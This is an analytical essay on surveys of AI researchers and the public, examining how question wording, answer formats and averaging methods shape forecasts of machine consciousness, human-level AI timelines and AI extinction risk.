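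Some leading theorists have expected conscious machines to be fairly easy to build. According to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of global workspace theory, and two collaborators argued in a 2017 article that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious. One collaborator was Hakwan Lau, a prominent defender of higher-order theory. Supporters of quantum theories reach the opposite conclusion. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) contrasts the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that ordinary computation cannot produce consciousness, with Geoffrey Hinton, who believes that some AI already has subjective experience.

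A little arithmetic shows how strongly a person's theory can affect their answer. Suppose someone is unsure which of several theories is true. Their overall probability that a machine is conscious should be an average of the probabilities under each theory, weighted by how much they believe each one:

P(conscious) = Σ P(theory) × P(conscious, if that theory is true)

Two hypothetical experts are considering the same machine and agree about all its features. Both think it has a 50% chance of being conscious if the right software is enough for consciousness, and no chance if consciousness requires life. The first is 80% confident that software is enough, which gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The second is only 10% confident, which gives an estimate of 5%. A survey that collects only the final estimates would not reveal why they differ by a factor of eight.

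Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a more elaborate model on this principle. They sorted theories of consciousness by what each treats as decisive: outward behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect inside the system, the organisation of a living body, or the body's interaction with its environment. They applied the model to current language models, varying the weight given to each type of theory and the interpretation of the evidence. The probability of consciousness ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%, and the choice of theory affected it as much as the interpretation of the evidence did. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and is not an estimate of the true probability.

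*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) also separates theory from evidence. Experts rated how far language models from about 2024 had particular features that might indicate consciousness. The project team then fed the average ratings into a model, once for each of several theoretical stances. This division is sensible because a specialist can judge whether a system monitors its own states without deciding whether self-monitoring amounts to consciousness. But only six experts rated every feature, and ten more rated some. Each calculation also started, before any evidence, from a probability of consciousness of about one in six, and a different starting point would have changed the results.

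Survey respondents may reason less carefully than these models assume. In Francken and colleagues' data, people's answers about machines did not correlate significantly with their views on what consciousness consists of, such as whether it requires a system to represent its own states. Their answers had a modest but significant correlation (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match) with the belief that science could explain consciousness completely in biophysical terms. Some respondents may have been expressing a general attitude towards science when they said machines could be conscious.

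### Why did AI researchers and the public give similar dates?

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and tested whether researchers and the public differed in when they expected AI systems to have subjective experience. They found no significant difference (p = .383). If the two groups held the same views, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 38% of the time. With more than 1,400 respondents, a large difference would probably have shown up, but the groups' views could still differ somewhat.

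One explanation is that technical expertise adds little here. Training a neural network teaches researchers a lot about what it can do, but not whether doing it involves experience. Researchers should be better than the public at predicting which capabilities AI will have by 2034, but that advantage would hardly show in the forecasts if most of the uncertainty is about which capabilities, if any, come with consciousness. The researchers were also no more confident in their own forecasts than the public, with a median confidence of 51% against 52%. Most respondents in both groups rated the expertise of neuroscientists, psychologists and AI ethics researchers as very or extremely important for deciding whether an AI system had subjective experience.

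The two groups may also have drawn on the same sources. AI researchers read the same news as everyone else, and few of them study consciousness. Even among Caviola and Saad's participants, several based their forecasts partly on predictions of when AI would match human abilities. One cited the 2022 ESPAI, and another took a published figure of 0.1% as a lower limit for 2030. Caviola, a social scientist, said in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that he usually deferred to his survey's results when people asked for his own view. If many people borrow their estimates, agreement between two groups adds much less evidence than if each had worked out its answer independently.

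A third possibility is that the groups reasoned differently and happened to arrive at similar dates. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no ability on the list that a majority of AI researchers thought required it. People who think a good therapist must have feelings have a reason to expect conscious machines as soon as AI becomes good at therapy, and researchers are less likely to draw that conclusion. But the public also gave a higher probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience, with a median of 25% against the researchers' 10%, a statistically significant difference. The first tendency would make the public's forecasts earlier and the second would make them later, so the two could partly cancel out.

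We can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right. Caviola and Saad's participants, many of whom had thought about digital minds professionally, also gave a 50% chance by 2050, even though they were considering only machines with a roughly human capacity for welfare. Specialist knowledge may make little difference to the date, or participants who were unsure may have chosen 2050 because it is a round number. A better test would be to ask consciousness researchers the same questions Dreksler and colleagues used, along with which theories they accept and where they got their expectations about AI.

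## How much do answers change with the wording of the question?

If some people named 2050 because it is a round number, the format of the question influenced their answer. Psychologists call it a framing effect when answers change because of a difference in wording or format that should not matter, such as asking for a risk in the form "1 in 20" instead of "5%". Adding "within the next 100 years" to a question about extinction changes its meaning, so the answers should change too.

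Organisers can give each format to a random part of the sample and measure how much the answers differ, though they cannot score the answers to see which format works better. AI Impacts has repeated several such comparisons across rounds of ESPAI. It also tests its questions on volunteers who think aloud as they answer.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI used two formats to ask when HLMI would arrive. Half the respondents saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible by each. The other half saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until the chance would reach each one. Answers in both formats are points on the same curve, so someone who gives a 50% chance by 2047 in one format should give 2047 as the 50% year in the other.

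In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that the 50% point was 34 years away (2057) in the fixed-years format and 17 years away (2040) in the fixed-probabilities format. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to give each format to half the sample. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

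The 17-year gap is larger than the change in opinion that attracted attention at the time, when the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. The format cannot explain that change, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Even the more distant of the two 2023 forecasts was closer than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

Dreksler and colleagues made the same comparison for forecasts of AI systems with subjective experience and found no significant difference between the formats (p = .882), which seems to contradict ESPAI. However, their fixed-probabilities format did not let respondents answer "never", and they warn that this may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

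Answers to a separate question show how much that restriction could matter. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will *never* have subjective experience. At least half the public therefore put the chance that AI systems will ever have it at 75% or less, so they could not accurately name a year in which the probability would reach 90%. Respondents who were asked for that year had to name one anyway, and the public's median was 2075. In the fixed-years format, the public's median probability for 2100 was only 60%. The gap was smaller among researchers, who gave 70% by 2100 in the fixed-years format and 90% by 2100 in the other.

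The statistical test compared median forecasts, so it is a poor guide to this upper end of the curve. ESPAI found its effect in three rounds, and a single null result from a format without "never" is not enough to dismiss it. The format may still matter less for consciousness than for HLMI.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

A much larger effect appeared in a survey that accompanied the XPT. Its organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known odds, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

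The median probability given for human extinction this century fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Taken literally, the new answers mean that the typical graduate thought human extinction this century was less likely than a given baby becoming president.

The organisers changed two things at once, the answer format and the examples, and left half of the possible combinations untried:

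| | No examples | Examples with known odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Median 5% | Not tried |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tried | Median 1 in 15 million |

Either change could have produced most of the drop. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen or thought of. The "1 in X" format brings lotteries to mind, which lowers estimates, and the lightning example lowers them too. Percentages may raise estimates, because the ones people see in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. On this account, both formats bias the answers, and at least one of the two medians must be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

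The "1 in X" format can also mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes that mistake and wants to express serious concern will write a large X, and so report a tiny probability. This is a reason not to treat the lower median as the corrected one. The same guide recommends giving statistics in more than one format together, for example "5%, or five people in every 100". Survey organisers could do the same by showing each respondent their answer in the other format and letting them revise it.

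Other surveys of Americans suggest that asking for percentages isn't enough to produce stable results. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years among 395 people recruited online, the same as the XPT graduates' median. But Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its own earlier survey, in which the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, far above the graduates' 2%. The most common answer in that survey was about 1%, so reporting it instead of the median would change the result by a factor of about fifteen.

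None of these people were experts. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' subject knowledge and mathematical training may protect them from swings this large, though they accept that a similar effect might apply. In October 2025, AI Impacts knew of no other observation of the effect in any group. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, which is indirect evidence that a percentage format doesn't force practised forecasters to give large numbers. Few AI researchers have practised forecasting, so this doesn't show how they would answer.

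### Does 5% really mean 5%?

The "1 in X" result suggests that ESPAI respondents who think extinction extremely unlikely may write 5% because it looks like a small number. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. She adds that many respondents gave much higher answers, and that it would be strange if people who wrote 5% meant less than 1% while people who wrote 10% or 50% meant those numbers literally.

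Confusion about small numbers cannot explain why the median answer was at least 10% on the question about losing control of AI systems. In the published distribution, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median would still be at least 10% even if everyone who answered below 10% really meant zero.

The median is more sensitive to inflated answers on the question that asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. On that question, 42% of the answers were below 5%, and another 20% were below 10%. Grace allows that many answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this wouldn't change the median, because those answers are already below it. If two-fifths of the people who answered from 5% to 9% had also meant something below 5%, the median would drop below 5%. For it to reach one in a million, nearly all the answers from 1% to 4% would have to be inflated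 too.

So Grace is probably right that rounding did not create the 5%. But people can sincerely arrive at 5% without rounding, even when the real chance is far lower. Titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The friend knows almost nothing about volcanoes, feels that 99% confidence in "no" would be arrogant, and says 5%. Titotal puts the real figure at about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, so the friend's answer is roughly 700 times too high.

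AI Impacts has mixed evidence on whether an answer of 5% is only a polite expression of ignorance. If it were, one might expect the number to shrink as people learned more, but respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. However, people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so the comparison doesn't show how thinking changes a given person's estimate. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little also had a median of 5%, which could mean that the view is widespread or that people write 5% when they have no view.

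### Dividing 100% among the options

When people assign probabilities to a list of options, they tend towards equal shares. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, who studied this in the early 2000s, called it partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the organiser divides the possibilities. In their account, people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little. They found the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even specialists in decision analysis showed it.

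ESPAI's long-run question offered five outcomes, so equal shares would be 20% each. A simple model shows what even a modest drift could do. Let *b* be what a respondent really believes about one outcome, *n* the number of options, and *d* the strength of the drift, from 0 for none to 1 for completely equal shares:

reported probability = d × (1/n) + (1 − d) × b

With five options and no drift, a reported 5% reflects a belief of 5%. The underlying belief falls to 3.3% with a drift of 0.1, to 1.25% with a drift of 0.2, and to zero with a drift of 0.25. A fairly small bias could therefore account for the entire median answer.

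The direct questions about extinction provide a check. They offered no list, and the natural division is between extinction happening and not happening, so equal shares would be 50%. People who drifted toward equal shares should therefore have given noticeably higher answers to these questions. The median was 5% or 10% on all four, so by this measure the five-way list did not produce the result.

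The means are less reassuring, at 9% for the five-outcome question and 16.2% for the direct question about AI advances in general. If both questions described the same event, reproducing that gap in the model would require a drift of 0.24 and an underlying average belief of about 5.5%. The events differ somewhat, so this is only a rough guide. But the "extremely bad" outcomes in the five-outcome question should, if anything, cover more than extinction and similarly severe disempowerment, so its lower mean is harder to explain by the difference in meaning alone. Not everyone spread their answers across all five outcomes, as 36% of respondents gave zero to at least one of the two extreme ones.

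The risk of partition dependence is greater for the Delphi study of late 2025, which offered five levels of severity. An expert with no idea would divide the probability equally and give the top level, "catastrophic", 20%. The highest mean for that level was 21.5%. The experts' answers fell when they assumed precautions, so they were not simply dividing the probability equally. Still, nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% is judgment about AI and how much comes from the number of levels. Giving half the panel a version with three levels, or with several levels above "catastrophic", would have shown how much the number of levels mattered.

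### When 50% means "no idea"

Surveys that ask for probabilities often get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin proposed in 1999 that many people who write 50 mean "I don't know", as people sometimes do when they say "fifty-fifty", and aren't estimating a probability.

On the extinction questions, people who answer 50% because they have no idea affect the mean much more than the median. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents give answers that average 5%, and the other ten write 50% for this reason. The mean rises from 5% to 9.5%, while the median hardly moves. Anyone who quotes the mean as the experts' estimate may therefore be including answers that only meant "I don't know".

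The problem is more serious on questions where the median is near 50%. ESPAI asked how likely respondents found the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance (41–60%)". When the survey asked instead for the probability of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI, the median was 20%. The shorter period explains some of the difference, but "even chance" is also the natural answer for someone who has never thought about the argument.

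Dreksler and colleagues found a median estimate of 60% for people's chance of recognising subjective experience in an AI system. They took this as a sign that both groups were unsure, because it was close to 50%.

Answers for neighbouring dates sometimes help show whether 50% means an even chance or "no idea". Caviola and Saad's participants gave median probabilities of 40% for a digital mind by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. People using 50% to mean "no idea" would have had little reason to change their answer with the date. The fixed-probabilities format avoids this problem because the organisers supply the 50% and respondents supply the year, although unsure respondents can then fall back on a round year. A simpler option would be to ask anyone who answers 50% whether they mean an even chance or don't know.

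### A share of votes reported as a probability

Reports can also introduce wording errors that weren't in the questionnaire. The first LEAP survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, one each for slow, moderate and rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, did the same, and said the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

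The panellists had instead forecast the result of a vote. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. Bouchard compares this with an election, where forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

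To see how far apart the two numbers can be, take a panellist who thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 80% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects 10% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Her best estimate of the share is then:

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%

She would answer 17%, though she believes the probability is 10%. A colleague who is certain that progress will not be rapid, but has a lower opinion of the panel, could also answer 17%. We can't work out what probability each person believes from their answer without knowing what they expect of the other panellists.

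Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the format in reply to Bouchard, arguing that asking about the panel's future verdict gives the question a checkable outcome and so lets the organisers reward accurate answers. At first he also defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided the report made clear that they concerned the best-matching scenario. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in both places. The corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

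Some panellists may have confused the two questions when they answered, as the report did before its description was corrected. If so, the 23% is an average of vote shares and probabilities, and the correction could not fix that. This also limits the use of the panel's 2026 risk forecasts, which assumed either slow or rapid progress. Combining those forecasts into one overall figure requires the probability of each scenario, and the 23% is not such a probability.

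Bouchard originally complained that none of the scenarios described little or no further progress. The list might therefore have led panellists to treat the slow scenario as a minimum. In that scenario, household robots could already make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. With both readings possible, it is unclear what a vote for "slow" would mean. Only a second version of the question, with different scenarios, could show how much the choice of options affected the answers.

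### Which findings survive a change of wording?

Comparisons between answers are less sensitive to wording than the answers themselves. If a format pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, the effect largely cancels when both sides of a comparison use that format. That is why the shift towards earlier dates for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 is more credible than any of the dates. The graduates' median for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered as "1 in X". The proportion barely changed, although the estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million. Karger made a similar case for the XPT when he told Luisa Rodriguez that it was important to document how the numbers "compare to each other".

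| Finding | What changed in the wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI by a particular year | Fixed years or fixed probabilities | Did not survive: 2057 or 2040 |
| The public's chance of extinction by 2100 | Percentage, or "1 in X" with examples | Did not survive: 5% or 1 in 15 million |
| AI researchers' median for an outcome as bad as extinction | Four questions, all answered in percentages | Survived: 5% or 10% |
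| 70% of AI researchers want more priority for safety research | With or without an extra example about biased AI | Survived |

Comparing answers cancels out the effect of a question's format only if the format affects both sides equally. AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT answered the same questions, but superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. If answering in percentages inflates estimates more for people with less practice, the format accounts for part of the eightfold gap between the two groups' median probabilities of extinction from AI.

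The researchers' 5% stayed stable when the question changed the cause, the time limit or the list of outcomes, and AI Impacts calls the finding "robust across question variants". But all four variants asked for a percentage, and the largest framing effect on record appeared when the organisers stopped using percentages. A survey the size of ESPAI could test the two combinations missing from the graduates' experiment and repeat the other two with AI researchers. The 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question in 2023 could have been split into four groups of about 330, far more than needed to detect a hundredfold difference. Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP was including tests of framing and that the institute would publish the results.

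## Do the answers fit together, and how are they combined?

We can check whether a survey's answers agree with one another, even though we can't yet check whether 2047 is the right date for HLMI. The answers are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%. An outcome also can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen, so human extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than human extinction from AI in general. For the same reason, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2033 than by 2043.

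### Why incoherent answers must be wrong somewhere

People who break these rules lose accuracy whatever happens. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to extinction through loss of control and a 10% chance to extinction from AI of any kind. A colleague answers 15% to both questions. The table shows the sum of each person's squared errors, as in a Brier score, so a lower total is better.

| What happens | Answers of 20% and 10% | Answers of 15% and 15% |
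|---|---|---|
| Extinction through loss of control of AI | 1.450 | 1.445 |
| Extinction from AI in some other way | 0.850 | 0.745 |
| No extinction from AI | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The colleague does better in all three cases, so the researcher could improve the answers without learning anything about AI. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other set has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every outcome. Their proof covers every scoring rule under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe, provided the scorer adds up the penalties for separate questions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to much weaker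 conditions.

Coherence doesn't make anyone accurate. The colleague could have answered 99% to both questions and still have obeyed the rules.

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 206 of the 2,752 people who gave dates or probabilities for AI milestones contradicted themselves at least once, by saying that a milestone was less likely to have arrived by a later year than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues reasonably treated these answers as mistakes and removed them, so the published forecasts are more coherent than the raw answers. The remaining inconsistencies appear only when we compare different groups of respondents.

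### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, but the forecast puts it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

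The individual answers show the same gap before any averaging. In Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of the data for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), the median probability of reaching HLMI within 20 years was 30%, compared with 2% for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But according to Adamczewski, the forecast chance of FAOL by 2051 is 20%, while that of HLMI is slightly more than 50%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would need to put the chance of a disruption that rules out full automation by 2051 at about 60%, since 0.4 × 50% is 20%. That seems too pessimistic for disruption to be the main explanation.

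The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Most of the jobs they named were in skilled professions, with computing and mathematics the largest category. Thinking about hard cases could lead respondents to give a later date, and people asked about "every task" may not have thought of any.

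Or respondents may have understood the questions differently. When AI Impacts tested its questions, it saw signs that people might associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. Some might also have given the date when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The two forecasts could then both be coherent, but neither would quite match its definition.

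Readers usually hear only about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### When the part looks likelier than the whole

The answers to the 2023 extinction questions were inconsistent. A disaster caused by losing control of AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. But 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster when asked about losing control of AI, and only 47% did when asked about AI advances in general.

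Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so the inconsistency is between different people's answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so if every researcher would have given the general question at least as high an answer as the narrower one, its average would also have been at least as high, apart from chance differences in who saw which version. If the general question's average is lower for reasons other than chance, at least some researchers would give incoherent answers, though they might notice and correct them if they saw the questions side by side.

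To see whether luck could explain the gap, we can compare it with its standard error, the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone. For two means it is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, and *n* is the number of respondents. Chance produces a gap of more than two standard errors less than one time in twenty. These are the results, calculated from the figures that Grace and colleagues published:

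| Measure | Loss of control | AI in general | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave at least 10%, 2023 | 51.4% | 47% | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean answer, 2023 | 19.4% | 16.2% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Mean answer, 2022 | 20.5% | 15.7% | 4.8 | 1.8 |

The gap between 51% and 47% could be due to chance. The gap between the 2023 means is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 means differ in the same direction. The inconsistency is probably real but small. One plausible cause is that "human inability to control" AI describes how the disaster would happen, and psychologists have long known that people often find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it.

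The medians, 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general, make the inconsistency look larger than it is. Many respondents choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

The answers to the third extinction question, which added a limit of 100 years, fit the rules. Their mean was 14.4%, lower than the 16.2% for AI in general with no time limit. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace uses this relationship to argue that researchers who see a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance over all time. That is correct if the researchers' answers are coherent. But the same reasoning, applied to the 10% median for loss of control, implies a median of at least 10% for AI in general, and researchers who answered that question directly gave a median of 5%.

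### Thirteen years closer in fourteen months

The forecasts also changed a great deal between survey rounds. These are the years by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

People should change their forecasts when they learn something surprising. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and a 13-year change in the HLMI date could be a sensible response if researchers had underestimated how quickly language models would improve.

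Chance and changes in the sample don't explain the whole shift. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities, and excluded the most extreme answers. The HLMI date moved about 12 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 17 years. The FAOL date moved an estimated 38 years closer, but the interval was 13 to 62 years, so the size of that change is very uncertain. HLMI forecasts from respondents at the venues AI Impacts added in 2023 differed by only about three months from those of researchers at the original two conferences.

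The forecasts for nearer milestones are mixed. Both rounds included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Respondents in 2023 expected 21 of them sooner than respondents in the earlier round had, and 11 later, and the average date moved only one year closer. If researchers had concluded that AI was improving much faster at everything, these dates should probably have moved further. However, the date for automating AI researchers moved about 22 years closer between rounds, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. Someone who now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner has a reason to bring their HLMI date forward by more than their date for a task like folding laundry.

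The history of the FAOL forecast is harder to defend. The predicted date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, a period of rapid progress, and then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Part of the reason is that only 97 people answered in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The forecast curve is also so flat that adding a few percentage points to everyone's probabilities can bring the 50% date forward by decades. In Adamczewski's calculation, the chance of FAOL takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 733 years to reach 80%.

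Each ESPAI round surveys mostly different people, so comparing rounds can't show how individuals change their minds. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) recontacted people who had taken the 2016 survey and matched 49 respondents' 2016 answers to their 2019 answers. The group's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from larger samples of researchers moved only from 2058 to 2060. With 49 people, the 14-year change was not statistically significant, and ESPAI later found a change in the opposite direction.

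Researchers in 2023 probably did expect HLMI sooner than researchers had in 2022, and had some reason to. The 48-year change for FAOL reflects both new information and sampling error, and the method of reporting magnifies both.

### From three answers to one date

No respondent had to draw the curves from which these dates come. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts then fitted a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of smooth curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, and two numbers determine the shape and scale of each one. For every year *t*, AI Impacts averaged the probabilities from all *n* respondents' curves:

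F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, and it may not match any respondent's own view. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, although neither thinks the chance is close to that.

Fitting the curves introduces some errors. A gamma curve can pass through any two of a respondent's points but not always through all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, Adamczewski found that the fitted curve implied 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, but when he replaced them with curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed. Zhang and colleagues also note that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, although some people think HLMI may never arrive.

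### Mean, median or geometric mean?

The choice of average can make a much bigger difference. Besides the mean and the median, forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To combine *n* forecasts, we multiply their odds, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability:

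G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is G/(1 + G)

Here are five invented answers to a question about a catastrophe, followed by three versions in which one person changes their mind:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| The lowest falls to exactly 0% | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |
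| The highest rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean is almost the same whether the most sceptical person puts the risk at one in a thousand or one in a million, but it rises steeply when the most worried person gives a higher estimate. Neither change affects the median. The geometric mean is sensitive to very small probabilities, which is useful if the people who give them have good reasons. If those people are overconfident, it gives their answers too much weight, and a single answer of 0% makes the геometric mean zero whatever everyone else answers.

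Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted XPT participants' forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 into yearly risks. The mean was 0.12% a year, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.0055%, so the choice of average changed the result by a factor of up to about 22. Grilo had first removed seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Including them would have made the geometric mean zero. Grilo suspects these forecasters meant that the risk was astronomically small, but removing their forecasts excludes some of the most sceptical participants from the average.

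Medians have another weakness, which is that they can break the rules of probability even when every respondent obeys them. Suppose three people divide 100% among outcomes A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Third person | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

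One of the three outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The medians add up to only 0.90, and the geometric mean of odds does slightly worse, with a total of 0.88, while means always add up to 1.

The ESPAI question about the long-run impact of HLMI has the same problem on a larger scale. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives medians of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which add up to 75%. The means are 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which add up to 100%. The five medians therefore can't serve as one coherent forecast, though the shortfall isn't a sign that respondents were confused. Someone who needs probabilities for a cost-benefit calculation has to rescale the medians or use the means.

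Medians do preserve order, however. If every respondent rates the part no more likely than the whole, the median for the part cannot be higher than the median for the whole. Using medians therefore does not explain the inconsistency between the extinction questions.

None of these methods is always best. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that define the gamma curves, citing evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts. Applied to the 2016 answers, their method gave 2058 for HLMI, close to AI Impacts' 2061. Measuring how much any kind of averaging improves accuracy requires questions whose answers are now known.

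### One forecast for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two ways of describing the same event, so a summary should combine them. He gave the two sets of answers equal weight and took the median at each year instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
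| Both together, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one.)

Combining the questions stops people from quoting whichever date suits them, and moves the 50% date from the familiar 2047 to 2073. But the combined forecast reaches 80% sooner than either of the others. This is because the median is unaffected by how long the most doubtful respondents expect to wait, while the mean includes their low probabilities for centuries.

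Pooling makes sense only if respondents took the two questions to be about the same thing. If those asked about occupations were thinking of robots or of actual layoffs, 2073 is halfway between the dates of two different events. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines two question formats that produce very different dates, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to 2047 as well. He is less sure about the averaging, and has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

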